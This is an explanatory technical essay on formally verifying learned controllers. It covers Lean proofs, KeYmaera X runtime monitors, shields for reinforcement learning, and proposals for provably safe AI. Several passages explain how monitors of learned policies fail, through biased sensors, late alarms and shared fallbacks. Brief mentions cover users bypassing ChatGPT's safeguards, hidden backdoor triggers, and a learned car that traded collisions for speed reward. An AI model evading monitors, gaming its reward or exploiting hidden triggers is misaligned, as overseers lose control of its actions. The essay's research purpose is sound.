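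The theorem assumes that there is no noise. If the measured rise can be wrong by up to 0.1 degrees, the estimate y/φ can be wrong by up to 0.1/|φ|. If one unit of heat gives a measured rise of 0.6 degrees, the radiator's strength is between 0.5 and 0.7, so it could be above the limit of 2/3. If ten units give 6 degrees, the strength is between 0.59 and 0.61, which is below the limit. An input of 0.001 also satisfies φ ≠ 0, but the estimate could then be wrong by as much as 100.

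Mejari and colleagues also treat ARX models, which predict the next output as a weighted sum of recent outputs and inputs. They prove that any two different sets of weights give different predictions for at least one signal. The proof uses signals that are 1 at a single moment and 0 otherwise, so that each prediction depends on only one weight. If two models make the same predictions for all these signals, all their weights are equal.

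The signals in a single recording may not be enough to determine the model, though. Suppose an engineer fits the model xₖ₊₁ = axₖ + buₖ to data from the working thermostat, where the true values are a = 1 and b = 0.5. Because the policy always sets uₖ = −3xₖ, the data determine only a − 3b, which is −0.5. The values a = 0.7 and b = 0.4 fit equally well. If the engineer uses those values and changes the policy to uₖ = −4xₖ, the model predicts that the error will shrink by 10% every minute, but in the real room it changes sign every minute without shrinking. To tell the two models apart, the engineer has to add some heat that doesn't depend on the temperature.

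### Recovering the noise

The main theorem of Mejari and colleagues is their corrected version of Ljung's lemma about disturbances. The disturbance v(t) is the part of the measurements that the input doesn't explain. The model builds it from fresh noise e(t) with fixed weights h(k):

v(t) = h(0)e(t) + h(1)e(t−1) + h(2)e(t−2) + …

The lemma gives weights h̃(k) that recover e from v. Engineers use this kind of calculation to find the noise that each candidate model implies, and they prefer the model with the smallest noise.

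The Lean theorem has three hypotheses:

1. The absolute values of the h(k) have a finite sum, and so do those of the h̃(k).
2. The series with coefficients h̃(k) equals 1/H(z) for every complex z with |z| ≥ 1, where H(z) = h(0) + h(1)z⁻¹ + h(2)z⁻² + ….
3. The average size of the noise, E|e(t)|, stays below some fixed limit for all t.

The third hypothesis doesn't require the noise to be independent or to average zero. White noise of finite variance, which Ljung assumes, satisfies it.

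The proof first multiplies the series for H(z) and 1/H(z). Their product is 1, so

h(0)h̃(0) = 1, and h(0)h̃(n) + h(1)h̃(n−1) + … + h(n)h̃(0) = 0 for every n ≥ 1

Next, it applies the weights h̃ to v and substitutes the formula for v. This gives a double sum of terms h̃(k)h(s)e(t−k−s). Grouping the terms by total delay k + s turns the coefficient of each e(t−n) into one of the sums above. The coefficient of e(t) is 1, and all the others are 0.

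The regrouping is valid if the absolute values of all the terms have a finite sum. The expected value of that sum is at most the bound on E|e(t)| multiplied by the two finite sums from the first hypothesis. Because the sum is non-negative and its expected value is finite, it is finite with probability one. There are only countably many times t, so with probability one the recovery works at all of them.

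An example shows what can go wrong. If v(t) = e(t) − ½e(t−1), the recovering weights are 1, ½, ¼ and so on. After n terms, the sum is

e(t) − 2⁻ⁿe(t−n)

For ordinary noise, the second term soon becomes negligible. Ten terms reduce it to about a thousandth of an old noise value, so a recording doesn't have to go back far. In the counterexample e(t) = 2⁻ᵗ, the noise ten steps earlier was 1,024 times as large, so the second term always cancels the first.

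The theorem assumes the weights h are known, but an engineer has to estimate them. Mejari and colleagues explain in prose why their hypotheses follow from Ljung's. They don't prove how close an estimate comes to the true parameters after a given number of noisy measurements, or that it approaches them at all. For the numbers in a contract, this is the most important missing result. Mejari and colleagues know of no earlier work on system identification in a proof assistant.

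*AI4SLT* (2026), a Lean library for statistical learning theory, comes closer by bounding the prediction error of least-squares estimates, including linear regression, when the noise is independent and Gaussian. But accurate predictions don't imply accurate parameters, as the thermostat with a = 0.7 and b = 0.4 shows. An engineer would also have to check that data from a running loop meet the theorem's conditions, because each minute starts at the temperature the previous minute produced.

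### What 300 good stops support

One measurement could bound the radiator's strength for all time only because the model assumes that the strength never changes and that the measurement error has a known limit. Brakes perform differently at each stop. The next stop could fail even if every earlier one succeeded, so no amount of data can prove that every stop reaches 6 m/s².

Tests can still limit how often failures occur. Let p be the probability that a stop falls short of 6 m/s² at some point. If stops are independent and all have the same p, the probability that 300 in a row succeed is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 0.01 this is

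0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

and for a larger p it is smaller. Brakes that fail in 1% of stops or more would therefore produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. In this sense, 300 clean tests support, at 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most about 1%. They don't show that p is below 1% with a probability of 95%. That would also depend on how common bad brakes were before the tests.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the general formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers harm. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

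| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The first row is relevant because UN Regulation 13-H allows up to six stops per test, including any the driver needs for practice. Six successful stops alone would be weak evidence of a low failure rate. If one of 300 stops fails, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%, so an engineer who repeats a failed stop must still count the failure.

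Making tests independent is harder than running many of them. Suppose the 300 stops come from 30 cars, each making ten, and the result depends only on the car's tyres. All ten stops by one car then have the same result, so the 300 stops provide only as much evidence as 30 independent tests, and the limit is 9.5%.

The result also applies only to roads and tyres drawn from the same conditions as those in the tests. If all 300 stops were on dry roads, they provide no evidence about wet roads. If one emergency stop in ten happens on a wet road, all of those stops might fail, and the overall failure rate could be nearly 11%.

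The calculation counts successful stops and ignores the measured decelerations. Suppose the measurements average 7 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.2. If decelerations followed a normal distribution with exactly these values, a stop below 6 would have a probability of about one in 3.5 million. This is far stronger than 1%, but it depends on the shape of the distribution in a range where the tests produced no measurements. Ice could cause an occasional stop at 1 m/s² without affecting the other stops.

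### Putting the result into a theorem

An engineer can put the test result into the conclusion as a probability. The braking theorem shows that a collision is possible only if some hypothesis fails. Assume that all the others hold, so that a collision requires a shortfall in braking. Then the probability of a collision is at most the probability of a shortfall:

```lean
import Mathlib
open MeasureTheory ENNReal

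theorem collision_rare {Ω : Type*} [MeasurableSpace Ω]
    (μ : Measure Ω) (Collides FallsShort : Ω → Prop)
    (p : ℝ≥0∞)
    (core : ∀ ω, Collides ω → FallsShort ω)
    (hp : μ {ω | FallsShort ω} ≤ p) :
    μ {ω | Collides ω} ≤ p := by
  refine le_trans (measure_mono ?_) hp
  intro ω h
  exact core ω h
```

Here ω is one emergency stop with all its circumstances, and μ gives probabilities. The hypothesis `core` comes from the braking theorem and involves no probability, while `hp` comes from the tests.

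*Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) describes a Lean proof with the same structure for the LASSO, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero. A core theorem without probabilities assumes that certain random errors stay within limits. Separate hypotheses bound the probability of exceeding each limit, and the *union bound* adds these bounds to limit the probability that any of them is exceeded. For the car, if the braking assumption fails in at most 1% of stops, the distance assumption in at most 0.5% and the timing assumption in at most 0.1%, a collision happens in at most 1.6% of stops, even if the failures are related.

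The union bound weakens quickly as the number of stops grows. With a failure rate of 1% per stop, it limits the probability of a collision in ten stops to 10%, and for 100 stops it gives no information. If the stops are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 falls short is at most 63%. The 95% confidence level of the tests that support `hp` further qualifies the result. If three sets of tests each support one number at 95% confidence, the procedure can produce at least one wrong limit up to 15% of the time.

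Alternatively, the engineer can keep "every stop reaches 6 m/s²" as a hypothesis and support it outside Lean with the test report. This keeps the theorem simple and its conclusion free of probabilities. However, the tests don't prove the hypothesis, and a reader of the Lean file can't see how strong the evidence is. Koopman and colleagues object that treating a "worst" value as certain when it is only probable just hides the problem.

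They don't want to put probability distributions through the braking equations either, because that could lose much of the benefit of a proof. They propose dividing driving conditions into regions, such as dry level roads and icy hills, with fixed limits for each. Within a region, a proof without probabilities applies. The uncertainty is then whether the car has chosen the right region.

### Cautious and tight bounds

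Suppose the weakest of the 300 stops reached 6.1 m/s². A tight contract might use b = 6, and a cautious one b = 5, which raises the distance at 20 m/s from 36.0 to 42.8 m. Counting failures gives both contracts the same 1% limit, because no stop fell below either value. The cautious contract is safer because it allows for some wear or a slightly worse road, but the failure count can't measure that benefit without an assumption about how the results are distributed.

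Koopman and colleagues analyse Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that Intel's subsidiary Mobileye developed. Its rule for following distance resembles the braking rule but subtracts the distance in which the car ahead can stop. A cautious estimate therefore assumes that one's own car brakes weakly and the car ahead brakes hard. The car ahead may have better tyres than the manufacturer fitted, so its data sheet doesn't give a safe upper limit on how hard it can brake.

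Koopman and colleagues calculate distances for two cars at 90 km/h, with a response time of half a second. When the car ahead can brake at up to 1 g (9.81 m/s²), the results include:

| Least braking of the following car | Following distance |
|---|---|
| 0.6 g | 40.5 m |
| 0.4 g | 70.3 m |
| 0.3 g | 100.1 m |
| 0.1 g | 338.2 m |
| 0.05 g | 695.3 m |

A single contract that covered ice would require nearly 700 m even on a dry summer road. Dividing the conditions into regions avoids this.

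### Keeping the number valid as the brakes wear

A clean test record describes the brakes and tyres as they were when tested. Pads wear, tyres lose tread, and an owner may fit cheaper tyres. The manufacturer can choose b, but whether that value remains valid depends on the owner, the garage and the inspector, so a usable contract has to specify who remeasures the braking and how often.

Legal inspections alone are too infrequent to show that a car still brakes as hard as assumed. According to *Directive 2014/45*, EU Monitor's summary of the law, cars need their first test four years after registration and then one every two years. If braking weakens by 0.1 m/s² a year, a car that just passes at 5.69 m/s² could be down to 5.49 m/s² by its next test. A contract with b = 5.4 m/s² would allow for this and require 39.8 m at 20 m/s, but it would still leave out wet roads and hot brakes. Koopman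 and colleagues suggest that a car could also test its brakes by applying them occasionally, though they expect that much more work is needed to do this at an acceptable cost.

If a new measurement is lower than b, nobody has to redo the proof, because the theorem covers every positive b. The operator only has to change the number in the program, most safely while the car is parked. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 34 m from an obstacle, has room to stop if b is 6, but needs 37 m if b is 5.4. If the operator changed b at that moment, the theorem's starting condition `hd₀` would be false, and the theorem would guarantee nothing about that stop with the new b.

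## Learned policies behind a verified runtime monitor

A car's computer can compare the car's motion with the model several times a second, while inspectors may test its brakes only every two years. André Platzer and his colleagues have combined this kind of runtime monitoring with proofs about learned policies, using KeYmaera X instead of Lean.

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover that handles computation and continuous motion together, and its applications include ground robots and railways (Platzer, 2019). Its small core has about 2,000 lines of code, according to *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers* (Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues, 2021). *Formally Verified Differential Dynamic Logic* (Bohrer, Rahli and colleagues, 2017) proves in both Isabelle/HOL and Coq that the prover's logic is sound. *Embedding Differential Dynamic Logic in PVS* (Slagel, Muñoz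 and colleagues, 2024) presents a verified version of the logic built inside the proof assistant PVS.

Nobody appears to have published a Lean counterpart of this monitoring method for physical machines. The nearest work is on software. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call that a language model proposes against a policy written in Lean, and its guarantee also depends on faithful observations.

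### Two monitors from one proof

KeYmaera X proves formulas of the form

init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe

Here ctrl lists the actions a controller may choose, plant gives the equations of motion, and the star repeats the two any number of times. The formula means that every run starting in a state satisfying init ends in a state satisfying safe. For the braking car, init requires that the car isn't reversing and has room to stop. In ctrl, the car may always brake, and it may accelerate if its distance is at or above the threshold. The plant moves the car for up to τ seconds, and safe means d ≥ 0. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same formula for a train that must stop before the end of its permitted track.

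Like the control envelopes that Hellwig and colleagues verify with zonotopes, ctrl permits a set of actions instead of prescribing one. Every policy that stays within this set is safe in the model, so a learner can search these policies for the fastest or smoothest.

ModelPlex, a tool in KeYmaera X, derives two runtime monitors from the formula and proves them correct. The *controller monitor* takes the current state and a proposed action, and allows the action only if ctrl permits it. At 20 m/s and 35 m from the obstacle, it allows braking and rejects acceleration, because the threshold is 36.0 m.

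The *model monitor* compares the state before a step, the action and the state afterwards, and passes the step only if the plant's equations could have produced it. If a car accelerates at 2 m/s² from 20 m/s for 0.1 seconds, its new speed must be 20.2 m/s and it must have covered 2.01 m, so a new speed of 20.1 m/s fails the check.

In the Lean theorem `never_hits`, the hypothesis `hu` combines a claim about software with a claim about tyres. The controller monitor checks the software claim, while the model monitor checks the tyre claim and the equations in `hv` and `hd`.

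Real sensor readings don't match an equation exactly, so a monitor that checked exact equations would raise an alarm in nearly every cycle. The model therefore has to allow ranges, such as braking of at least 6 m/s² and speed readings off by up to 0.1 m/s, and the safety proof has to cover all the values in those ranges.

### Safety during learning

Fulton and Platzer place both monitors around an ordinary learning algorithm and call the result Justified Speculative Control. Each cycle has four steps:

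1. The model monitor compares the last step with the model.
2. If the step fits, the learner chooses among the actions that pass the controller monitor.
3. If the step doesn't fit, the learner may choose any action at all.
4. The machine acts, and the learner updates its estimates from the new state and the reward.

Fulton and Platzer prove that every state the learner reaches is safe if KeYmaera X has proved the formula, the real machine starts in a state that satisfies init, and it always responds to a permitted action in a way that plant allows.

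The proof is an induction over cycles, like the one for the braking car. It doesn't depend on how the learner chooses among the permitted actions, so the theorem holds for a table or a neural network, and it holds from the first step. The convergence theorem for Q-learning, by contrast, concerns only the limit of an infinite run.

The method assumes that the learner observes the complete state and that every state has at least one permitted action. The guarantee also covers a policy that an engineer extracts after training, if the engineer supplies a fallback policy known to be safe.

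The guarantee no longer holds at the third step in the cycle. The proof justified the permitted actions only for a model that has just failed, so it no longer gives a reason to prefer them. On a wet road, the model monitor can detect that the car is braking too weakly, and the learner is then free to accelerate towards the obstacle. The controller monitor applies again as soon as one step fits the model, but the theorem may not, because the car may no longer have room to stop.

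Fulton and Platzer also tried a variant that, after a mismatch, measures how far the observed motion is from the model and rewards the learner for reducing that distance.

### Simulated cruise control

The experiments use Q-learning in a simulation of one car following another. The follower can brake, accelerate or keep its relative speed. After training, Fulton and Platzer ran each learned policy from 12,848 starting states, leaving out those from which even full braking would end in a crash. The table counts the starting states that led to each outcome:

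| Training steps | Learner | Crashes | Loses the car ahead | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | With monitors | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 1,000 | Without | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 100,000 | With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| 100,000 | Without | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The monitored learner never crashed, as the theorem predicts, but mostly because it braked too much. After 100,000 steps, it still fell behind the car ahead from 96% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that it falls behind from fewer states than the ordinary learner, but their table shows more than five times as many. It followed steadily from more states than the ordinary learner, though that is a weak comparison because the ordinary learner still crashed from 82% of the starting states after as many steps.

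In a second experiment, the model was sometimes wrong because the simulator moved the cars 2 units closer together with a probability of 5%. The monitored policies crashed from 3 starting states after 1,000 training steps, 7 after 10,000 and 5 after 100,000. The variant with a goal after a mismatch crashed from 2 states, compared with 3 without the goal. When Fulton and Platzer raised the probability to 50%, it crashed from 34 states, compared with 41. They report one count for each setting, so these differences could be due to chance.

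Each jump lasts only an instant, and the model is accurate again afterwards. A wet road is a harder test because the model stays inaccurate.

### Acting safely under several models

A year later, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) replaced the single model with a list of candidates, each with its own safety proof and monitors. The learner may take only actions that pass the controller monitors of all remaining candidates. After each step, it removes every candidate whose model monitor fails.

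Suppose the candidates for the braking car are a dry road, where full braking gives 6 to 8 m/s², a wet road, where it gives 4 to 5 m/s², and an icy road, where it gives 1 to 2 m/s². At 20 m/s, the car may at first accelerate only if the obstacle is at least 206 m away. Once it has ruled out the icy road, 53.0 m is enough, and once it has also ruled out the wet road, 36.0 m is enough.

The car has to brake to rule out candidates. In half a second of full braking, it loses at least 3 m/s on the dry road, 2 to 2.5 m/s on the wet one and at most 1 m/s on ice. If each speed reading can be off by 0.1 m/s, the measured loss can be off by 0.2 m/s, and the three ranges still don't overlap. But over one 0.1-second cycle, the measured ranges for dry and wet roads overlap, so a monitor that compares only one cycle at a time might never tell them apart.

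The candidate models also have to predict different motion. If they specified only minimum decelerations of 6, 4 and 1 m/s², a stop at 7 m/s² would fit all three, and the car could never rule out ice.

The safety theorem mainly requires that one candidate model be accurate and that every state have an action that all remaining candidates permit. The learner never removes the accurate candidate, because that candidate's monitor never fails. Every action the learner takes is therefore safe under the accurate model, even if it doesn't yet know which model that is.

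A second result covers learners that deliberately run experiments. Suppose that, for each wrong candidate, every state has a safe action that would show it to be wrong, and that the learner keeps taking such actions with some positive probability. Then, with probability one, only the accurate candidate eventually remains. The car can't meet this condition when it is stopped, because braking then reveals nothing.

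Fulton and Platzer produce the candidates with *model updates*, which change a model and its proof together. One update replaces an unknown constant with a measured number, another adds a disturbance to the equations, and a third lets a fixed obstacle move in a circle. KeYmaera X can check the new proof after each update.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method in the cruise-control simulation with a lasting error, an unknown constant that multiplied the follower's relative acceleration. The constant could change between episodes but not within one. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no crashes, while Justified Speculative Control had 204. They designed the experiment to meet the theorem's main condition, that the list cont ​ain the true model. They also translated the monitors into Python by hand, so the proofs don't rule out translation errors. They note that a verified compiler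 for such models already existed.

The list can't easily represent a road that changes. If the car rules out wet roads in a dry tunnel, that candidate stays off the list when the car exits, and no remaining candidate is accurate for the whole drive. Fulton and Platzer restore the full list when a new subtask begins, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing after an intersection. Restoring the list works for the tunnel only if the car can identify where the road may change.

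### Bounds that tighten during a journey

A short list of candidates doesn't suit a quantity that can take any value, so Feng and colleagues prove safety for a range of values and narrow the range while the machine runs. They call the result an adaptive *shield*, the usual name for a monitor that blocks or replaces unsafe actions.

In one example, a train that receives the command u accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield relies only on the weakest braking that its current bounds on θ and φ allow. Suppose the strongest braking command is u = −1 m/s², θ is at least 0.8 and φ is at most 0.1. The weakest braking is then 0.7 m/s², and the train needs up to 286 m to stop from 20 m/s. If measurements later show that θ is at least 0.95 and φ is at most 0.02, the weakest braking rises to 0.93 m/s² and the distance falls to 215 m.

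Dividing the difference in acceleration between two measurements by the difference in command gives an estimate of θ. If the commands are close together, the divisor is small and the division magnifies the measurement noise. Feng and colleagues assume Gaussian noise, which can occasionally be very large, so the shield guarantees safety only with a chosen probability.

They also require that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. An operator who lowers b at 20 m/s can make a safe state unsafe, whereas this shield starts with cautious bounds and only relaxes them. The shield therefore depends on θ and φ staying fixed. If the brakes weaken on the way, it keeps relying on a bound that is no longer true.

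The bound on a quantity that varies along the track, such as slope, loosens as the train moves. Suppose a downhill slope adds at most 0.05 m/s² to the train's acceleration at its current position, and this effect changes by at most 0.001 m/s² per metre. The bound 100 m further on is then 0.15 m/s², unless the train measures again.

### Shields for unknown probabilities

In a Markov decision process, an action may lead to an accident only some of the time, usually with unknown probability. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) allows each transition probability to lie anywhere in a set. Its shield keeps the chance of violating the specification below a limit as long as the true probabilities lie in those sets.

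The shield does this by tracking how much risk the learner may still take. Suppose the limit is 10% and the learner makes one decision. A fast action fails with a probability between 5% and 15%, and a slow action never fails. The shield uses the worst case of 15%, so the learner may choose the fast action with a probability of at most two thirds. A shield that used a single estimate of 10% would let the learner always choose the fast action, which would break the limit if the true probability were 15%.

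The shield is only as reliable as these sets, which come from sampled data. A thermostat with five temperature bands and four settings has up to 100 unknown transition probabilities. To have 95% confidence in all 100 intervals together, an engineer can allow each one an error probability of only 0.05%. If a setting never leads to the coldest band in 300 trials, the upper limit for that transition is then 2.7%. The limit was 1.0% for the 300 failure-free brake tests, which were used to estimate only one probability.

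Data alone cannot show that a transition is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the engineer knows which transitions can occur or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability.

Tests of the shield used simulated environments, including a version of Pacman, with up to 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. The robust shields met the required safety level. Shields that used single estimates often missed it when samples were scarce, though they often earned high rewards. In one Pacman environment, however, small samples made the sets so wide that no robust shield could meet the safety level.

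The samples came from a simulator, where accidents cause no harm. On a real road, the car would have to collect them before it had a shield to protect it.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that a shield that limits the probability of an accident must sometimes block a policy that is within the limit. Suppose the limit is 50% and a coin toss sends a robot to one of two rooms, each with a safe action and an action that always causes an accident. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one room is within the limit, whichever room it is, but a policy that takes it in both always causes an accident. The shield observes only the room the robot has entered, not what the policy would have done in the other. To guarantee the limit, it has to forbid the dangerous action in at least one room, which also blocks the policy that takes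 that action only there.

### A safety net that didn't fit the vehicle

Kopylov and colleagues applied the KeYmaera X approach to a US Army off-road vehicle. A neural network steers the vehicle through a series of waypoints, and it must reach each one with the right heading. They proved two theorems about a model of the vehicle. First, the actions the monitor permits keep the vehicle in a region from which it can still reach the waypoint. Second, in every state in this region, the vehicle either has reached the waypoint or has at least one permitted action.

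The proof took several months of work and was, to the researchers' knowledge, the largest safety proof in KeYmaera X. An earlier safe region excluded too many of the route planner's waypoints, so they enlarged it and proved the theorems again.

In a simple simulation, the network reached more than 99% of feasible waypoints, and the monitor worked. The real vehicle responded more slowly and less accurately than the simulated one. Kopylov and colleagues retrained the network in a more detailed simulation, and the Army's evaluators reported that the retrained network kept closer to the planned path than the existing controller did.

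The verified monitor could not be used on the real vehicle, so the network drove without it. The model in the proof assumes that steering takes effect instantly, and the real vehicle is too different for the result to apply. At 5 m/s, for example, a vehicle whose steering takes half a second to respond travels 2.5 m before it starts to turn. Kopylov and colleagues doubt that their manual methods would work for a model with several wheels, friction and delays.

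In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch (2024) proposes a way to connect proofs and training more closely. The safety proof represents the network only by a contract that specifies which outputs are allowed in each region of inputs. A separate tool checks the network against the contract, much as Marabou does for Daggitt and colleagues, and the same proof can include contracts between other components. If the network breaks its contract, a monitor switches to a fallback. The training reward includes a safety margin so that the fallback takes over less often. The paper reports no experiments, and Mitsch lists detecting differences between simulation and reality as an open challenge.

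### What a proof assistant checked

KeYmaera X checked the proofs about motion, while the theorems about learning have proofs on paper:

| Work | Checked in KeYmaera X | Proved on paper or not proved |
|---|---|---|
| Justified Speculative Control | The cruise-control model and its monitors | The theorem about safe learning |
| Several candidate models | The candidates' safety proofs | The theorems about learning and the Python code |
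| Waypoint navigation | Both theorems about the vehicle model | The network's performance |
| Robust shielding | Nothing | All the theorems |
| Verification-driven learning | Nothing | The whole framework, which is a proposal |

Feng and colleagues leave the safety proof for each shield to its designer, who can check it in KeYmaera X. Heck and colleagues' proofs are also on paper.

The theorem about Justified Speculative Control would probably be easy to state and prove in Lean, since its proof is an induction over steps. It would be harder to prove that the monitors correctly represent continuous motion, which ModelPlex does in KeYmaera X.

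### Faults that the readings hide

Monitors can use only what sensors measure. Suppose the car's distance sensor always reads 2 m too far. When the obstacle is 34.0 m away, the sensor reads 36.0 m, so the controller monitor allows the car to accelerate when it is travelling at 20 m/s. In each cycle, the reading falls by exactly the distance the car has travelled, because the readings before and after contain the same error. The model monitor therefore passes every step, even though the car hits the obstacle at 4.9 m/s.

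A second sensor could reveal the fault if its error were different. The engineer could also allow for an error of up to 2 m in the contract, as `never_hits` does with e, but someone would have to know that errors this large can occur.

### Alarms that come too late

A monitor can also detect a mismatch too late for any action to prevent a collision. The earlier car accelerates for one cycle and then brakes on a wet road, which provides 4 m/s² of deceleration instead of the assumed 6. After 0.1 seconds of braking, its speed is 19.8 m/s, but the model allows at most 19.6. With an exact speedometer, the model monitor raises an alarm immediately. By then, the car is 32.0 m from the obstacle and needs 49.0 m to stop. It hits the obstacle at 11.7 m/s, the same speed as without a monitor.

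The alarm could hardly have come sooner, because gentle acceleration shows little about how well the tyres grip under full braking. The car would have had to test its brakes earlier, as Koopman and colleagues suggest and as the learner with several candidate models does when it experiments. Until then, it would also have had to keep enough distance to stop on the worst road it might be on.

Mitsch suggests that engineers could also get early warnings by comparing how close the controller comes to its safety limit in simulation and on the real machine. If the real margins are consistently smaller, something about the plant or its surroundings may have changed, even though the machine has not yet crossed a limit. For the wet road, this would help only if the car had already braked there.

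### A fallback that depends on the same brakes

After an alarm, the system usually switches from the learned policy to a simpler fallback, such as full braking. The fallback's safety proof also uses a model of the plant. If the tyres grip less than the model assumes, that proof and the guarantee for the learned policy stop applying at the same moment. The problem is worse for a drone, which can't stop in mid-air with its motors off, so its fallback has to use the same motors as the learned policy and cope with the same wind.

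An engineer can give the fallback a weaker contract than the one the monitor checks. Suppose the controller keeps enough distance to stop when braking at 4 m/s², while the model monitor raises an alarm whenever braking falls below 6 m/s². On a road that allows 5 m/s², the alarm goes off and the car still stops in time. At 20 m/s, the car needs 17 m more clear road before it may accelerate than if the controller assumed 6 m/s². On ice that allows only 1 m/s², the alarm also goes off, but the car may still hit the obstacle.

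## The proposal to prove AI systems safe against a model of the world

The braking theorem covers one car and one obstacle. Some researchers want AI systems that are far more capable than a braking controller to come with the same kind of guarantee. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper with 17 authors, propose building it from three parts:

- A *world model* predicts how the AI system's outputs would affect the world.
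- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces evidence that the system meets the specification, according to the model.

In `never_hits`, the equations of motion and the assumptions about brakes and sensors are the world model, the conclusion `0 ≤ d k` is the specification, and Lean is the verifier.

The evidence can be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a weaker form, an estimate that converges to that bound with more computation. As with the Q-learning theorem, convergence alone doesn't give the error after a day of computing.

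The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands, like the black-box driving program behind a safety controller. The world model is the demanding part, because it should include every future effect that matters to the specification. Distance and speed are enough for the car, but the effects of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice depend on what people do with the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that this would take a very detailed model, and that people disagree about what counts as harm.

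They argue that testing can't replace such a model. OpenAI had ChatGPT tested for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of release. An attacker can also hide a flaw that testers have almost no chance of finding unless they know the input that triggers it. They cite bridges as an example from engineering. About 25% of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this with load calculations and safety margins, so the example supports modelling more than formal proof.

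### How complete the model has to be

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned model of causes, which people test against models they trust |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
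| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of basic physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

A *sound abstraction* is a simpler model that allows everything the detailed system can do. If a car's brakes always deliver between 4 and 8 m/s², a model that allows any value in that range is sound, and a safety proof for the model also holds for the car. Dalrymple and colleagues put hand-written engineering models at level 4 or 5, but they define level 4 as requiring a formal proof that connects the model to physics. The braking model has no such proof, so level 3 describes it better.

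They rank specifications in the same way, from none at level 0 to a description of everything people might want at level 7. A limited property such as "never hits the obstacle" is at level 3. Unlike a reward, a specification must be possible to satisfy completely, so a system that has satisfied it gains nothing by optimizing further. The Q-learning car ranked hitting the obstacle above braking because points for speed outweighed the loss from a collision, a trade that a specification forbidding collisions doesn't allow.

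People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing what a person might do and making the verifier check every case, without predicting what the person will do. In the braking table, for example, allowing for an obstacle that may approach at up to 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, raised the required distance for a car travelling at 20 m/s from 36.0 to 41.2 m. If the person might sprint at 8 m/s, the same formula gives 63.7 m. The drawback is that the car has to keep this distance even from people who are waiting for a bus.

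The model may still be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to include that. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and the system provably meets its specification in the model for n steps. Then it meets the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A car that decides every 0.1 seconds takes 36,000 steps an hour. With ε at one in a million, the guarantee is 96.5% for one hour and 70% for ten. The formula requires ε to limit the chance of an error at each step, given that the model has been right so far. If ε limits only each step's overall chance of error, the union bound gives 64% for ten hours.

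Someone also has to justify the value of ε. By the formula used for the brake tests, justifying a value of one in a million takes about 3 million independent tests with no failures. The car takes that many steps in 83 hours, but steps on the same road with the same tyres are far from independent. On a wet road, for example, the model can be wrong at every step of a stop.

### Hardware that refuses unproved programs

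In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro call mathematical proof the only path that guarantees safe control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They made this stronger claim before co-authoring Dalrymple's paper.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose that software carry a proof that it meets a formal specification, and that computer chips run only software that has one. Drones, chip factories and DNA synthesis machines would also check proofs before acting. Under this plan, a terrorist who used AI to design and spread a virus would be stopped at every stage. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that even a superintelligent AI couldn't get around these checks, because it can't prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.

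They don't expect the programs in use to be neural networks. A network would learn how to do a task, and other AI tools would turn what it had learned into ordinary code that people can verify. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes an automated process that extracted Python code from a network that had learned to add. Researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and it is also easy to specify because everyone agrees on what addition should do.

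Tegmark proposes banning AGI that lacks at least quantitative safety bounds, as the law bans selling drugs that lack them. But drug companies get their figures from trials on patients, not from proofs about the human body, so the comparison supports requiring numbers more than requiring proofs.

### Proofs about programs and claims about machines

The philosopher James Fetzer objected to claims of this kind in his 1988 article *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. People can prove theorems about an abstract program because it is a mathematical object, but a computer running the program is a physical object whose behavior depends on cause and effect. In Fetzer's view, only observation can support claims about that behavior, and observation never gives the certainty of a proof.

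One reply to Fetzer's objection is to make the machine's behaviour a premise. TorchLean does this for rounding, with the hypothesis that a processor's arithmetic matches `IEEE32Exec`. The theorem about the program and the premise about the processor then imply a result about the machine. But nobody can prove the premise, so the objection still applies to it.

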